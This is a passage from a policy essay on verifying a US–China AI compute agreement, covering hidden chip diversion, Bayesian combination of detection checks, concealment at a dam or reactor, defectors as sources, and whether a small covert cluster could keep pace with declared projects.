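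Analysts still cannot trace about 1% of sales, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and some owners have scrapped old chips. Satellite images lead inspectors to half of the missing chips. Both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the rest. The world has about 280 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at that point, so the remaining 0.5% would be 1.4 million.

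Chips are harder to hide because they are concentrated in big sites. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that owners could declare. A state could try to keep 500,000 H100e off the list by structuring, which would mean dividing them among about 180 companies with slightly fewer than 2,800 each. An aggregation rule would catch companies with a common owner, and the chip makers' sales lists would still show 180 unfamiliar buyers.

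The supplement considers a more capable cheater, a Chinese government that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that, even if American officials carry out the plan competently, China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e out of 200 million. The median of 1.5 million does not account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

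That last year matters a lot because the stock is growing quickly. To grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 200 million at the start of 2029, the stock must slightly more than double each year, so factories would make over 100 million H100e in 2028 alone. The median diversion is about 1.4% of that output. If the negotiations took two years instead of one, a government that expected them to succeed would have longer to prepare.

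The smuggling record suggests the supplement's range could be too low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that brokers with no state plan behind them had moved about 3% of the world's stock past American controls by the end of 2025. Plan A assumes better enforcement before 2029. Smuggling is also easier than hiding, because a covert project would have to stay out of the loan and tax records that exposed some smuggled chips. But a government could also take chips from its own factories, which would leave no foreign customs or sales records. Until foreign inspectors have worked inside Chinese chip factories, it would be safer to plan for 3% than for 1.4%.

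### Combining weak signals

No single method finds every hidden site, so most proposals combine several. Bayes' rule shows how much each one adds. In its most convenient form, it multiplies the odds that a site is hiding something by a ratio:

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal at a hidden cluster ÷ chance of the signal at an ordinary site)

Suppose that exactly one of 1,325 sites, the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 MW, is a hidden AI cluster. Suppose also that a thermal test flags 90% of hidden clusters and 1% of ordinary sites. A flag then multiplies the odds that a site is the hidden cluster by 90, from 1:1,324 to 90:1,324, which is a probability of about 6%. Testing every site would produce about 13 false alarms.

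Inspectors then look at equipment suppliers' records for each flagged site. Suppose this check flags 80% of hidden clusters and 5% of ordinary sites, and its errors are independent of the thermal test's. A second flag multiplies the odds by another 16, raising the probability that the site hides a cluster to 52%. The expected number of false alarms falls below one.

| Sites searched | False alarms after the thermal test | False alarms after both | Chance that a site flagged by both is the hidden one |
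|---|---|---|---|
| 1,325 | 13 | 0.7 | 52% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 15 | 5% |

The second row uses the upper estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW. Evidence that would justify an inspection among large sites is weak among small ones, and inspectors would need another independent check before acting on it. These error rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them on sites whose owners were trying to hide.

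If inspectors visited only the sites that both tests flag, they would miss the hidden cluster 28% of the time, because both tests flag it only 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). Visiting every site that either test flags would reduce the miss rate to 2%, but inspectors would have to visit about 79 of the 1,325 sites, or nearly 1,800 of the 30,000. An agreement that allows each side only a few inspections a year therefore also limits how sensitive its satellite and record checks can usefully be.

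Bayes' rule also shows how much suspicion should fall when inspectors find nothing. Suppose the United States initially thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a hidden cluster at one of the listed sites. If inspectors find nothing, that estimate should fall to about 3% if they visited every site that triggers both tests, or about 0.2% if they visited every site that triggers either one. Neither search would provide evidence about sites that were never on the list, such as a building registered as a smelter that houses a cluster.

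### One act of concealment can defeat several checks

The multiplication is valid only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons, and a competent cheat would look for a single step that defeats several of them. In the scenario's worst case, China builds its covert project under a hydroelectric dam. This site weakens three checks, because the concrete hides the building from satellites, the river carries away the heat, and the turbines supply electricity that no utility bills for.

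Suppose each of the three checks misses 30% of hidden sites. If the misses were independent, only 2.7% of sites would escape all three. Now suppose that 20% of sites use a disguise that defeats all three checks, and that each check independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each check still misses 30% overall, so its test results would look the same. But just over 20% of sites now escape all three, more than seven times as many.

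Different tests can also raise false alarms at the same site. A bitcoin mine, for example, may fail both a thermal test and an electricity test. If half of the ordinary sites that fail the thermal test also fail the electricity test, counting only sites that fail both tests reduces 13 false alarms to about seven, and 300 to 150.

A nuclear reactor, like a dam, could power a site off the grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that covert generation may be possible on that scale. At that rate, a project with 500,000 H100e would need about 650 MW, which would take several such reactors.

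It makes more sense to add checks that still work when the building is hidden. Chip makers' sales lists are one, because hiding a building does not hide the purchase of its chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest borrowing design information verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which compares a nuclear plant's construction with its declared plans. At a declared data centre, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster. Teague and colleagues reach a similar view about the seabed, where no single method rules out hidden compute and each has to make up for the weaknesses of another.

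### People who know about the project

Even if a dam hid a secret data centre from outsiders, the people who built and ran it would know about it. Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities as ways to detect secret data centres, and rate these methods highly feasible within a year. That rating reflects how soon governments could use the methods more than how often they would succeed.

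The eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ in how they use human sources. Five include protections for whistleblowers, four include human intelligence or interviews, and two include monitoring where AI researchers work.

Whistleblowers come forward unprompted, so whistleblower protections matter most before anyone has spoken. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes the purpose of these protections as enabling employees to attest credibly to their employer's claims, so they are useful to honest developers too. Interviews can reach people who would never volunteer, but a government can coach its scientists or threaten their families. Inspectors can reduce this problem by choosing whom to interview and comparing the answers of people who had no chance to agree on a story.

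Monitoring researchers could help detect a hidden training run because few people can manage a very large one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Someone could watch for the same change among AI researchers. One researcher who stopped publishing would be weak evidence, since researchers often join secretive companies or leave the field, but it would be harder to explain why 50 specialists in training large models, all from one country, suddenly stopped.

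Past weapons programmes offer some evidence of how well human sources work. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified an undeclared uranium enrichment site at Natanz before it was operating. The Soviet biological weapons programme is much less encouraging. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be civilian and employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had no detailed inside account until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

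That history allows a crude estimate of the disclosure rate. If 5,000 of Biopreparat's staff understood its purpose, there was one decisive disclosure in about 80,000 person-years, counting the 16 years before Pasechnik defected. The table applies that rate, and one ten times higher, to a covert AI project that runs for ten years.

| People who understand the project | Chance of exposure at the Soviet rate | Chance at ten times that rate |
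|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 99.8% |

The figure of 5,000 is a guess, and one defection is weak evidence for a rate. The higher rate may well be closer to the truth for AI, because Soviet scientists could hardly ever travel, whereas many AI researchers have worked abroad and could earn a great deal elsewhere. But the table shows that a small headcount protects a secret better than loyalty does. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that an operation spread over many small sites could stay secret, but its argument from headcount does not apply to one large site with 200 informed staff.

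Hidden projects become easier for inspectors to detect over time, because people who leave still know about them. If a project with 1,000 informed staff replaces 150 of them a year, 2,350 people know about it by the tenth year. A commenter on *AI 2040* gives more reasons to expect hidden computing power to shrink. New leaders may change their minds, owners may be tempted to sell chips to a buy-back programme, and intelligence agencies' efforts accumulate. Hiding chips may also come to seem more outrageous as the agreement becomes normal.

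Human sources also produce false alarms. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States repeated his claims at the United Nations, but nobody found the laboratories, and he later admitted that he had made them up. As with a thermal image, how much an informant's report should raise suspicion depends on how often such reports are false. A report is most valuable when it names a place that inspectors can visit.

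*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the website of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also flood it with disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. It adds that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where case officers will operate. If so, human sources could become harder to meet just as they become more important. Plan A is more hopeful about the longer run. In its scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but their confidence depends on reliable lie detectors and monitoring tools that nobody has built yet.

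### Why a small project might not keep up

Whether 500,000 hidden chips would be dangerous is a separate dispute. Plan A argues that a project of this size would fall far behind, because computing power is a main driver of AI research. In its scenario, the world has 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 and uses about half for AI research and development, which gives the declared projects together 200 times as much research computing as the covert one.

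The time the covert project would take to match one year of the declared projects' work depends on how much computing power speeds up research. If research speed were proportional to computing power, it would take 200 years. But research usually has diminishing returns. If its speed rises with the square root of computing power, the covert project would need 14 years, and with the cube root, about six. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would take more than a decade before hidden AI could improve itself quickly enough to give China a decisive advantage.

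Plan A also makes nearly all AI research public, and it accepts that this would give the covert project new algorithms it did not have to develop. It would therefore have regulators steer the declared projects towards progress that comes from more chips, because the covert project cannot get chips from published research. By 2034, according to Hamamoto, the world in the scenario has 60 billion H100e. The covert project's 500,000 would be less than a thousandth of one per cent of that.

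This argument is about whether a covert project could keep pace with the declared ones, but under Plan A the declared projects pause in 2035, at roughly the level of the best human experts. A covert project would have no reason to pause, which is one reason *Introducing Plan A* says the two countries should finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two. The pause creates another danger. The agreement holds some computing power back from research, and either government could quickly redirect it if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, calls this computing power "dry tinder". A hidden cluster would add little to that risk, because the declared clusters are so much larger.

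### If declared computing is cut

Several proposals would shrink or freeze the world's computing power, which would make a hidden project of the same size matter much more. If an agreement cut declared research computing to 1 million H100e, a covert 500,000 would be a third of the total instead of half of one per cent. Declared AI would also be weaker, so it would be less help in finding the covert project or defending against what it built. In a long halt, even 100,000 hidden chips might matter, because covert researchers could spend ten years finding more efficient methods while everyone else had paused their research.

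Supporters of cutting the supply of computing make a good argument that it would slow progress toward dangerous AI. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario thinks that heavy restrictions on the supply could by themselves cause a delay of 15 to 30 years. The commenter who expects hidden chips to dwindle adds that governments should reduce the number of chips and factories during a halt and ban research into more efficient chips. If the agreement then broke down, everyone would resume with little computing power, rather than the billions of chips they would have under Plan A, and would take much longer to reach dangerous AI.

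Cuts to declared compute make a hidden project more important while the agreement lasts, but they make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Which effect matters more depends on whether secret cheating or open withdrawal is more likely. A state that expects to be caught cheating would probably withdraw openly, as countries have done from arms control treaties, so good inspections favour cuts. If inspections are poor, Plan A's large declared stock offers more protection.

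### If less computing is needed

Better algorithms would help a covert project under either policy. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to match the research computing of the declared projects in 2029 (100 million H100e). It covers two cases, in which algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate Pistillo and colleagues cite, or every two years. These times apply only if every improvement also works on the smaller cluster and no chips fail.

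| Hidden cluster | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 5.7 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 4.5 years | 12 years |

The pace of algorithmic progress matters more than whether inspectors can cut hidden compute from 1.5 million H100e to 100,000. At the faster rate of progress, that cut adds only three years, while a drop to the slower rate adds at least seven.

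Some improvements don't work on a small cluster, however. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario says that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If a covert project with 500,000 H100e got only a tenth of the doublings, it would need 57 years even at the faster rate, and most of its chips would have worn out by then.

A new kind of algorithm might instead need little computing to begin with. Some rough estimates put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, similar to one H100. If AI were that efficient, 500,000 such chips would equal half a million researchers. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asked whether the plan's model of covert projects allows for a rush to build such a brain-like system. The reply was that sudden improvements of this kind, at far below the leaders' level of computing, have rarely happened. That is a fair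 forecast for the next few years, but such an improvement is more likely to happen at some point over the decades that a halt might last.

The same commenter raised a figure that supports the plan. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the team behind the plan, the fictional company OpenBrain uses 4 × 10^28 FLOP at 30% utilisation to produce its most advanced AI. A cluster of 500,000 H100e would need about eight and a half years to perform that many operations, and one of 1.5 million would need under three. The figure is fictional, so it shows only that the plan's answer is sensitive to the size of the diversion when the required compute is fixed.

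Some critics would restrict publication so that a covert project could not copy new methods. One of them suggested that the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories to check that nothing dangerous spreads. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. Only fear of the technology itself would then keep them to the deal, not chip counts or inspections of large sites. The critic mostly accepted this and defended secrecy as a way to gain time.

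Ordinary computers seem a smaller worry for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could enlist secretly. The largest decentralised training run so far has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. But if efficiency doubles every nine months, in two and a half years the same model would take 0.5% to 1% of those devices.

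Experiments could settle part of this dispute. The parties to an agreement could give a monitored team all published algorithms and one two-hundredth of the leaders' computing power, then measure each year how far it lagged behind them. If the gap widened, Plan A would be right that a small project cannot keep pace, and inspectors could tolerate a few hundred thousand missing chips. If the team stayed 18 months behind, as small models did after GPT-4 on the benchmarks that Ball cites, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be a serious threat under any policy. Researchers could also test which new methods still help at smaller scale, which would replace the 90% figure with a measurement. No experiment can show whether a government would rather cheat in secret or leave the agreement openly, yet the choice between cutting and expanding declared computing depends heavily on that.
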